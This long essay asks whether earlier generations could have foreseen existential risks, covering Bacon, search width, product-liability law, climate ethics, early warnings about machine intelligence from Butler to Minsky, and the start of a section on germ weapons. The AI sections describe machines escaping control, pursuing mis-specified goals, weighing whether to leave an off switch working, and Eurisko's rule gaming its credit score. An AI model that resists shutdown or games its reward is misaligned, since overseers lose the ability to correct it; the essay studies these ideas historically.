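Bacon was 39 in 1600 and had published nothing on science, but he had been thinking about it for years. In 1592 he told his uncle Lord Burghley, the queen's chief minister, that he had taken all knowledge to be his province, and asked for a post that would let him put other people's minds to work as well as his own. Two years later he wrote a speech for the Christmas revels at Gray's Inn, his law college, in which a counsellor urges a prince to build a great library, a garden of plants and animals, a museum and a laboratory.

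In about 1603 Bacon drafted a preface, not printed until 1653, that comes remarkably close to what Shulman had in mind. In it he asked how he could best serve mankind. He wrote that lawgivers, founders of cities and men who overthrow tyrants do good over a small area and for a short time, while an inventor's work reaches everywhere and lasts for ever. A method for producing inventions, he thought, would be better than any single invention. He was comparing causes by how many people they help and for how long, as effective altruists do now.

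In 1600 a friend of Bacon's might have heard his case for science, but a stranger could not have read it. By 1605 *The Advancement of Learning* was on sale, in which Bacon tells James I that lecturers are badly paid and that a king who covers his spies' expenses should also cover the cost of experiments. By 1620 his argument about lasting benefits was in print in the *Novum Organum*, where he also attacks the belief that the sciences rise and fall in cycles and can never pass a certain point. He thought this kind of despair was the greatest obstacle to progress. It is close to the outlook that Moynihan says made lasting improvement seem futile, so evidently some people could reason their way out of that outlook.

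Bacon was not completely alone. The French scholar Louis Le Roy, whose book on the rise and fall of civilisations appeared in English in 1594, feared that Europe's learning would collapse as Rome's had, and he urged his readers to preserve and extend it for those who came after them. In 1637 René Descartes went further. He wrote in the *Discourse on the Method* that our concern should reach beyond the present, and that it is good to pass up things that might benefit the living in order to do others that will benefit our descendants more. (Moynihan quotes the same Descartes as a believer in plenitude, so it was quite possible to hold that view and care about posterity.)

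A donor in 1600 could also have paid for another professor of astronomy or geometry. The merchant Thomas Gresham had left money for public lectures in London, including lectures on both subjects, and they began in 1597. In 1660 a group that had gathered for one of Christopher Wren's lectures at Gresham's college founded the Royal Society. But a donor could also have wasted the money. When Johannes Kepler went to work with the astronomer Tycho Brahe near Prague in 1600, the emperor there was paying for alchemists as well, and a donor would have had trouble telling whether the astronomers or the alchemists deserved support.

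All this is good evidence that by the early 1600s a person could know that supporting inquiry might benefit people for centuries. It doesn't show that anyone could have connected science with humanity's survival. Bacon read a line in the Book of Daniel, about many people travelling and knowledge increasing, as a prophecy that science would advance in the last ages of the world. He wanted better medicine and more power over nature for however long the world had left. If MacAskill means that nobody in 1600 had our reasons for supporting science, he is right, but Shulman's donor could have chosen to support it for Bacon's reasons.

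It is harder to say whether the decision would have been a good one. If most existential risk now comes from technology, as Ord estimates, then science has created more danger than it has removed, and a donor who sped it up in 1600 may only have brought the danger forward. Bacon saw that knowledge could do harm. In a book of 1609 he listed poisons and guns among the products of mechanical skill. In the *Novum Organum* he answered that sound reason and true religion would govern how people used their new powers, which now looks too hopeful. His last work on the subject, the unfinished story *New Atlantis*, is more cautious. Its scientists warn the public of coming plagues, earthquakes and comets and advise them how to respond. They also decide together which discoveries to publish, and they swear to keep the rest secret, in some cases even from the state.

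MacAskill could reply, correctly, that hopes like these fall well short of knowing that science would be good for the long-run future. But philosophers still disagree about whether faster scientific progress makes humanity safer, so by that standard that knowledge isn't accessible to us either. A donor in 1600 could have made a reasonable bet on science, but only if he knew the right people or waited five years for Bacon's book.

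## How wide a search counts as reasonable

In 1600, five years before Bacon published his case for science, someone might have come across it by asking around at Gray's Inn, but not by reading books. To judge whether an idea like this was accessible, we have to fix the *search width*, which is how many kinds of sources the imagined altruist consults and how many of each. MacAskill and Shulman never put a figure on it, which may explain some of their disagreement.

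### Five degrees of accessibility

Accessibility comes in degrees. Roughly from the hardest ideas to find to the easiest, they are:

1. *Somebody had the thought.* It survives in a letter, a notebook or a remembered conversation, and at the time only friends and colleagues could have learned of it.
2. *It was in print.* Anyone with the right library and the right language could have read it, if they had known to look.
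3. *It was in well-known fiction.* Large numbers of people had met the idea, though mostly as entertainment.
4. *A deliberate catalogue of dangers would have included it.* Nobody need have drawn one up. The claim is that competent people who set out to list every threat to humanity would have put this one on the list.
5. *It was common knowledge.* An educated person knew about it without searching.

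In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published a calculation of how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. By about 1990 most educated people in rich countries had heard of global warming. Novelists weren't much help in between. In J. G. Ballard's *The Drowned World* (1962), the ice caps melt and the cities flood because of changes in the sun, so a reader could have learned to fear a hotter planet without learning that burning coal could cause one.

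Ideas don't always follow the order of the list. Stories about rebellious machines were familiar long before computer scientists discussed whether machines might escape our control.

The catalogue is also a different sort of test from the others, because nobody actually wrote the list. A historian can check whether a book existed or how well a novel sold. Shulman's claim that a movement would have found a danger may well be right, but it rests on his judgment of what competent people would have done.

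### Whether novels count

Shulman counted a broad search as reasonable. He thought AI and engineered plagues had both appeared in fiction prominently enough to occur to altruists who made a "wide-ranging search".

There is a good case for including fiction in the search. A popular novel reaches far more people than a technical report. Novelists can also write about possibilities that a careful scientist would avoid to protect his reputation. And someone listing ways humanity could end only needs to get the idea from fiction, because she can then ask an expert whether it is plausible.

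If one famous story is enough to make a danger accessible, then almost any danger was accessible, and the word no longer separates the dangers people could have foreseen from the ones they couldn't. By 1955 a reader could find stories of worldwide disaster involving an invasion from Mars (H. G. Wells), a belt of poisonous ether in the Earth's path (Arthur Conan Doyle), a lawn grass that smothers whole continents (Ward Moore) and walking plants that take over after nearly everyone goes blind (John Wyndham).

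This objection works against a searcher who stops at the novel, but Shulman's searcher can also ask specialists. In 1955, a physicist would have told her that there was no ether for the Earth to run into, and a computer scientist could have told her that Turing had publicly warned that machines might outthink us. So fiction can suggest a danger to consider, but she needs something more, such as a serious article or a letter from a specialist, before treating it as a concern worth acting on. She would still have to rank a long list of dangers, which is a separate problem.

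We have to apply the same width of search to ourselves as to earlier generations. If the altruist of 1955 can count every novel, so can we, and somebody has probably already published a story about whatever will frighten people most in 2090. With a search that wide, we would know nearly as much as our successors about which dangers are possible. If we allow only a narrow search, the altruist of 1955 looks ignorant compared with us, and we probably look ignorant compared with people in 2090.

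### How the odds depend on the number of sources

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the amount of reading. Suppose that one source in every 1,000 states a certain concern, and that our altruist picks her reading at random. Each source has a 0.999 chance of not mentioning the concern. The chance that *n* sources all fail to mention it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so her chance of finding it at least once is

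1 − 0.999^*n*

The middle column of this table gives the result. The other columns show the result if the concern is ten times more common or ten times rarer.

| Sources read | 1 in 100 states the concern | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

Someone who reads one source a week needs about two years to read 100 sources and 58 years to read 3,000. A lone altruist with a job might therefore have a 10% chance of finding the concern in a reasonable time. Thirty people who divide up the reading and share what they find can get through 3,000 sources in two years, which gives them a 95% chance. This is largely why it matters so much whether we imagine a single person or a movement.

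The chance depends almost entirely on the number of sources multiplied by the share that state the concern. Whenever that product is 3, the chance is about 95%. Nobody knows the share for any real danger in any real year, because nobody has a sensible count of everything an altruist in 1955 might have read. If the true share is a tenth of our estimate, the movement's chance falls from 95% to 26%. We therefore can't use the formula to work out whether a real person would have found a real danger. But it does show that "she could have found it" and "she would never have found it" can both be fair descriptions of the same library, depending on how many sources she reads.

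It also leaves out two things that pull in opposite directions.

People don't read at random. They follow references, ask friends and write to experts. If our altruist visits a computer laboratory, where perhaps one article or conversation in 20 touches on the danger from machines, then 60 of them give her a 95% chance of hearing about it. But she has to have a reason to visit the laboratory. Someone who has never heard of a danger can't direct her search at it, so her first encounter will usually be an accident, and it will usually come from something with a wide circulation. That is the best argument for counting fiction. (Directed reading can also make things worse. If everyone who worries about a danger publishes in a single journal and her library doesn't take it, she can read there for 58 years and find nothing.)

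But she may read about a danger without recognizing it as one, which lowers her chance of foreseeing it. If she notices only one in five of the relevant statements she reads, her chance after reading 3,000 sources is 45% instead of 95%. If she notices them all but needs to meet the idea twice before she takes it seriously, her chance is 80%. People do miss dangers this way. Arrhenius understood more about carbon dioxide than almost anyone else alive at the time, but he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

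### What a company must know

Judges have had to decide how much a person could have known, because compensation can depend on it. In the European Union, a company whose defective product injures someone generally has to pay compensation even if it took every care. In most member states it can avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is called the development-risk defence, and it comes from a 1985 directive. In an English judgment that appears in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, Mr Justice Burton recounts that discussion of the law began around 1970 in light of the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

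The British version of the defence depended on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have found the defect. The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that this would excuse companies that had merely followed the normal precautions of their industry. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because British courts could still read the statute in line with the directive.

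The standard is very demanding. Judges presume that the company had the most advanced knowledge in existence, whether or not it really did and whatever the habits of the industry. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale. The European Court of Justice did not define "accessible". It acknowledged that the condition is difficult to interpret and left the interpretation to national courts.

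Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* summarises an example given by Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the judges. An American university publishes a study in English in an international journal. An academic in Manchuria publishes similar research in Chinese, in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. A company has no excuse for missing the American study, but it might reasonably miss the Manchurian one.

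Arbour (2014), in *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence*, thinks that online databases may have made this problem moot. Marion Palmer and Caroline Moore, in their article for the law firm Hogan Lovells, agree that companies can no longer plead lack of access, but they think the difficulty is now sifting through the results. By their estimate, a search for papers on measles and encephalitis would have turned up a few hundred in 2000 and many tens of thousands by the time they wrote. An altruist in 1955 had far fewer papers to sift through but much more trouble getting hold of them.

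A familiar objection to this heavy burden concerns the "lucky" plaintiff, who wins by finding information in a field where nobody would have thought to look. Arbour cites the legal scholar Christopher Newdick on this point. Shulman's critics could make the same complaint about historians. Someone who already knows that AI turned out to matter can go back and find the one lecture that mentions it, but that tells us little about whether a person without that knowledge would have attended.

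Arbour also separates having information from putting it together. The makers of thalidomide tested it on animals and didn't find it toxic. Rats did not metabolise the drug, and people assumed humans wouldn't either. On one view the company lacked the knowledge, so the defence seems to apply, but on another it could have discovered the danger by adding proper human trials. A rich altruist could likewise have paid for research. If we count only what somebody had already written or said, we will underestimate what people in the past could have known, and we will do so more for a rich foundation than for a schoolteacher.

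Courts have disagreed about dangers that are known but unavoidable. A German court refused the defence to a company whose mineral-water bottle had exploded, because producers knew that this occasionally happened, even though they had no technical means of preventing it. Burton ruled the same way in the English case, in which 114 people claimed compensation for hepatitis C from infected blood. A Dutch court had allowed the defence in 1999, when a patient caught HIV from blood that the donor had given too soon after infection for any test to detect it. The German and English approach is better for judging what earlier generations could have foreseen. People in 1970 may have been able to do little about AI, as MacAskill says, but that isn't evidence that they couldn't have known about it.

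The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the defence. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive stays in force for older ones. It uses the judges' 1997 phrase, the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", but extends the period that counts. A company may have to answer for what scientists discovered while the product was still under its control, which can include any time when it could send out software updates. Countries that already hold companies liable for undiscoverable defects may continue to do so. Others may start, but only for specific kinds of product and on grounds of public interest.

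Tesauro's example applies very well to our altruist, since it is about where a text circulated and who could read it. Most of the rest doesn't apply, because under these laws the company has to prove a negative, and the court presumes that it knew things it may never have read. Legislators preferred that the company should usually bear the cost of an injury. That may be fair, but it has nothing to do with how likely anyone was to find the information.

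The law may be too lenient for our purposes in one respect. Arbour quotes an Australian textbook that concludes a company can apparently still use the defence when early tests suggest a drug might have a side effect but nobody has established that it does. Nearly all early warnings about new technology are of this kind. A longtermist who multiplies probabilities by stakes can't ignore a danger just because it is unproven.

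### What a person should have known

In *Should have known*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2017) argues that there can be things a person should have known even though her evidence left her in no position to know them. This happens when other people are entitled to expect something of her and she could meet that expectation only by having the knowledge.

A common example in this literature is a doctor who harms a patient because he hasn't kept up with the medical journals. He may have no evidence of the crucial study, since he never opened the issue. But patients are entitled to expect their doctor to read the journals, so he should have known. Goldberg thinks many of these expectations come from people's roles in shared practices like medicine, and others from morality and general standards of good reasoning.

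How much searching we can reasonably expect of someone in 1955 depends on their role. Nobody was entitled to expect an altruistic schoolteacher with a library card to look into the dangers of computers. But if a foundation took people's money and promised to protect humanity's future, its donors could reasonably expect it to have asked a few scientists what worried them. A computer designer might similarly be expected to have looked into the dangers of his own machines.

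In a note to *Should have known*, Goldberg mentions a case in which rubbish bins need emptying but no sanitation worker has seen them. He writes that it is tempting to say the Sanitation Department itself should have known. In 1955 there was no department for threats to humanity's survival. Governments looked out for enemy bombers and epidemics, but nobody had the job of asking what else could kill everyone. This also undermines an assumption sensible people often make, that if something so important were true, they would have heard about it. The assumption is safe only if somebody is looking and would pass the news on.

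Goldberg's standard doesn't measure how accessible a fact was, and he doesn't intend it to. One objection is that we can't fault people for lacking knowledge they had no reasonable way of getting. He replies that what someone should know often depends on what others may rightly expect of her, and he sees no reason to limit those expectations to what she could manage. That is defensible for doctors, but it means someone can fail his test for not knowing a fact she could never have found, or pass despite not knowing one she could have looked up in an afternoon.

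Evidentialists go to the other extreme and require no search at all. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1985), who say we should evaluate a belief by the evidence a person does have, however she came to have it. They accept that "justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions". This is a fair test of whether someone in 1955 was thinking sensibly, and most people who never worried about machines probably were. But it can't be used to work out what they would have found if they had looked.

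### When ignorance about the climate stopped being an excuse

Climate ethicists debate a similar question and try to put a date on the answer. Rich countries did most of the early burning of coal and oil, and many philosophers think they should therefore pay more of the cost of dealing with climate change. A standard objection is that the early emitters didn't know they were doing harm and that their ignorance was excusable. If that is right, these countries should pay only for what they emitted after their ignorance stopped being excusable.

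The most popular starting date for holding countries responsible for their emissions is 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, published its first report. Others prefer some point in the 1980s, when scientists' warnings began to reach newspapers and parliaments. The earliest proposed date is 1896, the year of Arrhenius's calculation. Starting in 1990 still covers more than half of all the carbon dioxide ever released from fossil fuels, but a country like Britain released most of its share earlier and would not be held responsible for it.

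How early someone could have known about global warming depends on how widely we expect them to have searched. In 1896, a factory owner would have had to read a specialist paper, and he would have found no warning in it, because Arrhenius expected the warming to be very slow and to do more good than harm. By 1965, a group of scientists had told President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might cause marked changes in the climate by 2000. Anyone could have obtained their report, though few people did. The scientists raised the idea of scattering reflective particles over the oceans as a remedy, but didn't suggest burning less fuel. By 1990, people hardly needed to search at all.

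A late date makes sense for assigning blame, since it would be harsh to blame an ordinary driver for not reading government reports in 1965. But a longtermist should have been alert much sooner. If she read the 1965 report and gave its warning only a one-in-five chance of being right, she already had good reason to pay for more research, and no reason to wait 25 years for governments to agree. Ignorance stopped being a reasonable excuse for her in the 1960s, or perhaps a little earlier.

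The philosopher Henry Shue answers the objection differently. He argues that ignorance can protect people from punishment without freeing them from the cost of the damage, much as someone who breaks a window by accident may still have to pay for it. This is a reasonable argument about emissions, but it doesn't help with our question because we aren't asking whether the altruist of 1955 owes compensation.

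### Searching without a duty or a field

A drug company, a doctor and a coal-burning country know where to look for dangers, whereas the altruist has to consider dangers from any source. The company, for example, can ask what might be wrong with a particular drug. A rule that the altruist should know the most advanced work in the relevant field doesn't help her, because her whole task is to find out which fields are relevant.

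At best, she can sample the relevant sciences. She could list the broad ways in which everyone might die or permanently lose their freedom, pick a few sciences that bear on each, read a general book on each science, and write to some of its leading experts. This search is much less thorough than a court would demand of a company within its own industry, but it covers far more subjects than any company has to.

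She also has no legal duty to search, so no rule sets how much she must read. But she has a reason to search, because it could make her money do more good. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that another year of reading would cost her 5% of her fortune and give her a 5% chance of finding a danger on which the rest would do three times as much good. Her expected result is then 0.95 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3), or about 1.05 times what she would achieve by stopping now. The year is therefore just worth it, but it would not be if the chance were 2%. Further reading also brings smaller gains. In the earlier illustration, the first 1,000 sources bring her chance of finding the concern to 63%, and the next 2,000 add only 32 percentage points.

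This suggests that anyone who takes the distant future seriously should search widely, but not without limit. For a lone altruist, it seems fair to call a danger accessible if it had appeared in a general book, magazine, broadcast or famous story in a language she could read, and if a good library or a specialist who answered letters would have confirmed that it could really happen. A movement with money could also be expected to use technical journals, conferences and paid translators, which would give it access to even some of the Manchurian research.

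This standard excludes most of the fictional catastrophes. Few astronomers in 1955 would have vouched for an army on Mars, and no botanist for the walking plants. The standard also excludes private remarks, unless the altruist knew the person who made them, and secret research, however large the movement. Excluding secret research matters most for germ warfare, because many of the people who knew the most about it worked in military laboratories and could not discuss it with outsiders.

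## What was said about machine intelligence before 1980

Secrecy was much less of an obstacle to learning about dangerous machines. Before 1980, people warned about them in a newspaper, on the radio and in the leading research journal *Science*. When MacAskill wrote his 2019 post, he had the impression that people such as Good and Turing had suggested an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever cleverer machines, but that no one had really worried about the risks.

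How wrong he was depends on what counts as worrying. An altruist could have learned four things from an early author: that machines might surpass people, that this might be dangerous, why such machines would be hard to control, and what people should do about it. The danger alone would have been enough to frighten her, but to do anything useful she would also have needed some idea of how people might lose control of the machines.

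### Before there were computers

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, had written it. He argues that machines are evolving far faster than animals or plants did, and that people are helping by giving them more and more power to regulate themselves. He predicts that over the ages they will become our masters, though they will probably treat us well, as we treat horses and dogs, because they will need us to build and repair them. He recommends destroying every machine at once, and says that if this is impossible, we are already slaves.

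Butler was at least partly joking (he says people would like nothing better than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and hardly anyone outside the colony would have seen the letter. But he reworked it for his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as John Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. An edition of his notebooks reprinted the original in London and New York in 1912. In the novel, a scholar persuades his country to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. He fears how quickly machines are changing, not the machines that already exist. He also argues that people won't stop improving them voluntarily, because anyone who falls behind loses out to competitors. This is a serious argument, and people still make it about AI companies.

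The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot". By 1923 audiences had seen it in Prague, New York and London. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, and a company sells them as cheap workers and soldiers until they revolt and kill every human except one. The company's director thinks of a safeguard too late. He wants each country to build its own robots and teach them to hate foreign ones, so that they can never unite.

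Fiction like this could have prompted an altruist to ask whether any of it was possible, and by about 1950 there were experts to ask.

### Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky

The BBC broadcast Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. The station, the Third Programme, was meant for serious listeners and had a fairly small audience, but the talk wasn't technical. A reviewer for the mathematics blog The Aperiodical (2018) was surprised to find that the script was a clear explanation written for the layman.

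In the script, Turing expects that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely hard to tell from a person. He warns that a thinking machine might outthink us, "and then where should we be?" People might stay in charge by cutting the power at the right times, he adds, but being outdone would still be a humbling experience for humanity. He compares this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which nobody worries about. He thinks the danger from machines is much closer and "can give us anxiety", since if it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

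Turing did worry, though not very urgently. He mentions switching the machines off only in passing and doesn't ask whether it would work. Elsewhere in the talk, he defends the idea that machines can be original by comparing programming a machine to planting a seed, which can grow without the gardener understanding germination. The comparison is also a good reason to expect trouble controlling machines, but he doesn't draw that conclusion.

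He was blunter in a lecture from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he gave on a BBC Home Service discussion programme. He said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip our feeble powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control as they do in *Erewhon*. He offered no advice about it. Anyone with a radio could have heard the lecture, but the text was harder to find. Decades after Turing's death, a journal printed it as the first in a series of documents that were not readily available.

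Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said more about control than anyone else of his time. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his books on it sold well. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes deciding to turn from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity about the dangers of the new technology. In 1949 he wrote an article on smart machines, *The Machine Age*, for the New York Times. The editor asked for a rewrite and Wiener supplied one, but the paper never ran it. A scholar found it in MIT's archives in 2012.

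Wiener put his case to scientists in a Chicago lecture in December 1959, which *Science* published in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He rejected the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. His main evidence was a checkers program at IBM that adjusted its strategy by studying the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the complete control of their makers.

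Wiener gives two main reasons why this matters. The first is that we may be able to understand anything a machine does if we study it for long enough, but the machine may finish before we do. A person who can't follow what the machine is doing won't know when to turn it off, even if the switch works perfectly. The second is that we may give the machine the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he realises he should have stopped it. If the military trains a machine on war games whose rules for winning don't match what the country really wants, the machine may win under those rules even if the nation doesn't survive. So Wiener argues that before we start a machine we can't easily stop, we need to be certain that we have given it the goal we actually want and not a "colorful imitation" of it. He also compares the machine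 to a slave whose owner wants him to be both intelligent and obedient, and thinks nobody can have both completely.

An AI safety researcher today would recognise nearly all of this. Wiener's advice is much less detailed than his diagnosis. He says that our understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance, and that scientists should use their imaginations and not assume that faster progress is always better, but he doesn't say how to do any of it.

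*Science* also printed a reply in September 1960 from Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. I think Samuel missed the danger, because a bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will. But an altruist who had read Wiener would have been sensible to consult a specialist, and Samuel, who was about the best person in the world to ask, would have told her not to worry.

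I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, contributed the idea of an intelligence explosion. His main paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, grew out of conference talks he gave in 1962 and 1963 and appeared in 1965 in *Advances in Computers*, a series for specialists. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

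Those words are almost everything Good says about control in the paper, and they don't help much, since we would need to have the machine under control before we could trust its advice on how to control it. He admits that the human race might become redundant. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, and Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". But the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, so an altruist who believed Good in 1965 would have paid to build the machine faster.

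Good had been more careful six years earlier, in a 1959 research report for IBM. He wrote that whether the explosion led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. He also thought it worth simulating intelligence on ordinary computers first, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. These remarks take up only a few sentences in a report that few people outside the field would have seen. He later became more pessimistic. According to James Barrat, who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, Good wrote in an unpublished autobiographical statement in 1998 that "survival" in the famous opening sentence of his 1965 paper should probably be "extinction".

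Shulman also lists Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, but the evidence that he warned of danger is poor. In a 1967 textbook, Minsky predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, but that prediction isn't a warning. The warning comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes him as saying that computers might take control and, if we were lucky, keep us as pets. The article also quotes him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. Still, *Life* sold millions of copies a week, so whatever Minsky said, many people read that a leading expert was worried.

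### Where the early authors had little to say

In the table, "argued" means the author gives reasons for the claim, "stated" means he makes it without much support, and "hinted" means a reader has to work it out from a remark or a plot.

| Author | Machines may surpass people | This is dangerous | Why control is hard | What to do | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Argued | Argued | Argued | Stated | After ages |
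| Čapek, 1920 | Stated | Argued, as drama | Hinted | Hinted | No date |
| Turing, 1951 | Argued | Stated | Hinted | Nothing | Within 1,000 years, if at all |
| Good, 1959 | Argued | Stated | Nothing | Stated | No date |
| Wiener, 1960 | Stated | Argued | Argued | Stated | No date |
| Good, 1965 | Argued | Stated | Nothing | Nothing | Probably by 2000 |
| Minsky, as *Life* quoted him in 1970 | Stated | Stated | Hinted | Nothing | 3 to 8 years |

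MacAskill's old impression fits Good's 1965 paper, the one people usually cite, fairly well. It doesn't fit Turing, and it is plainly false of Wiener. But I can see why he had it. Good, who worked out the intelligence explosion, was mostly excited about it. Wiener was alarmed about machines that act too fast on badly chosen goals, but he never mentions an explosion. Readers had to read both men to get the modern argument. Turing's lecture and Good's 1959 report each combine the two ideas, but only for a few sentences.

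Nobody in the table made a career of the problem either. Good spent most of his 1965 paper on how memory and meaning might work in the brain. An altruist in, say, 1966 could have found the danger in a decent university library, along with one good account of how it might arise, and then almost no proposals for what to do next. (Whether she would have picked it over nuclear war is another matter.)

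### What could an altruist have done?

Shulman thinks she could have done quite a lot. Scientists were uncertain about when AI would arrive, and he argues that people could reasonably have developed much more of the theory of *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals we want. MacAskill replies in his chapter that people could do little decades ago. If deep learning turns out to be the route to human-level AI, he says, then its success has taught us more about the shape that technical safety work ought to take. (Deep learning trains large networks of artificial neurons on examples, so that nobody writes the resulting program by hand.)

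For this he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Its problems include machines that cause harmful side effects because their goal leaves something out, machines that score well without doing what their designers wanted, and tasks whose results people can't check often enough. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of the first, and his war-game machine is an example of the second. His worry about speed is close to the third. The paper describes the problems much more precisely than Wiener did and suggests experiments on them, but an altruist in 1960 didn't need deep learning to see that they were problems.

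She could even have made some progress with the mathematics of the time. Take Turing's remark about turning off the power. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley asked when a machine would *let* someone turn it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine sees a 60% chance that its plan is worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Its options are:

- Go ahead regardless, for an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
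- Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- Propose the plan and let the owner veto it, for an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

A machine that wants what its owner wants, but isn't sure what that is, does best by leaving its off switch working. If it becomes certain that its plan is good, it no longer has any reason to do so. Expected utility had been a standard tool since the 1940s, so I. J. Good could have done this short calculation.

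The sum also shows the limits of that kind of work, because it assumes that the owner knows which plans are good and that the machine already has the right attitude to its owner. In 1960 nobody knew how to give a machine an attitude to anything. MacAskill is right about this part. A theorist could have described a safe machine, but couldn't have tested the description on anything much cleverer than Samuel's checkers player.

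An altruist could have guessed what kind of machine to study from the work of Turing and Good. Turing thought that making a machine think would be a lot like teaching, and in his lecture he suggested giving the teacher two keys to press, one for pleasure and one for pain. In 1965, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to be good with language, and to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, which is surprisingly close to today's systems. An altruist who took these ideas seriously could have paid someone to study what goals a machine trained by rewards would develop, and whether it might learn to get the reward in a way its teacher didn't intend.

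But Good was guessing, and he also suggested that the artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters. By the 1970s most AI researchers were writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols and had largely given up on neural networks. A sensible donor who consulted them would probably have funded research on the safety of rule-based programs, and much of that work would now be useless. I think this is the best point in MacAskill's favour, and he could have made more of it.

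Even so, rule-based programs could go wrong in instructive ways. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and gave credit to the ones that led to discoveries. One rule earned a very high score by adding its own name to discoveries that other rules had made. People worry about the same sort of cheating in modern systems, and it happened on an ordinary computer of the time. In 1982 Good proposed that a machine might work out a theory of ethics from many examples of behaviour that people call ethical. Lenat and Good got this far without deep learning and while working mainly on other things, so a few people working on safety full time from 1960 would presumably have done more.

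Later work gives some evidence of what they might have achieved. From about 2000, before deep learning took over the field in the 2010s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and a few others worked on the theory of controlling superhuman machines. They made the problem much clearer and persuaded a lot of people to work on it, but few of their technical results seem to have been used in the systems that companies now train. An earlier start might well have gone the same way. The altruist's money would then have bought an earlier field and a better statement of the problem, but not a solution. MacAskill would count much of that as investing rather than direct work, so he could grant nearly all of it and still say that direct spending achieved little.

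The early forecasts don't make waiting look safe. They ranged from three years to a thousand, and the experts didn't get noticeably closer to agreement. Some of Wiener's friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years and were about right, since one did in 1983. Good was too optimistic about ultraintelligence. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had mostly failed to deliver, and funding fell. But an altruist in 1965 couldn't know who would be right. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000. If she gave his view even a one-in-ten chance of being correct, she should have put the chance of such a machine within 35 years at 5% or more, which is high for a danger nobody was working on full time.

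Shulman seems right to me about theory, but MacAskill is right that nobody could have turned the theory into a method for making real systems safe. I would have given a 1960s altruist only enough money for AI safety to hire three or four good mathematicians to settle the argument between Wiener and Samuel.

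## What was said about engineered pathogens before 1980

In the 1960s, an altruist worried about germ weapons could have signed petitions and helped scientists lobby governments, while one worried about thinking machines would have had almost nobody to join. By 1976 most major powers had signed a treaty against germ weapons, and biologists had halted some of their own experiments until they could agree on safety rules.

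Some people who warned about disease feared that armies would use germs as weapons, and others that a laboratory would release something by accident. A few feared that somebody would deliberately design a disease capable of ending humanity. This fear was the last of the three to be stated clearly, and it is the one that matters for MacAskill's claim that an altruist a few decades ago wouldn't have thought of synthetic biology.

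### Germs as weapons

One commenter in the 2019 exchange traced the idea to Jack London's story *The unparalleled invasion* (1910), which he wrote in 1907 and set in 1976. In the story, Western governments panic about China's growing population. A scientist from New York's health office takes a secret plan to the president, and airships drop glass tubes full of germs on every Chinese city. Troops and warships turn back anyone who flees, and soldiers later kill the survivors. The story is viciously racist, and its narrator approves of the outcome.

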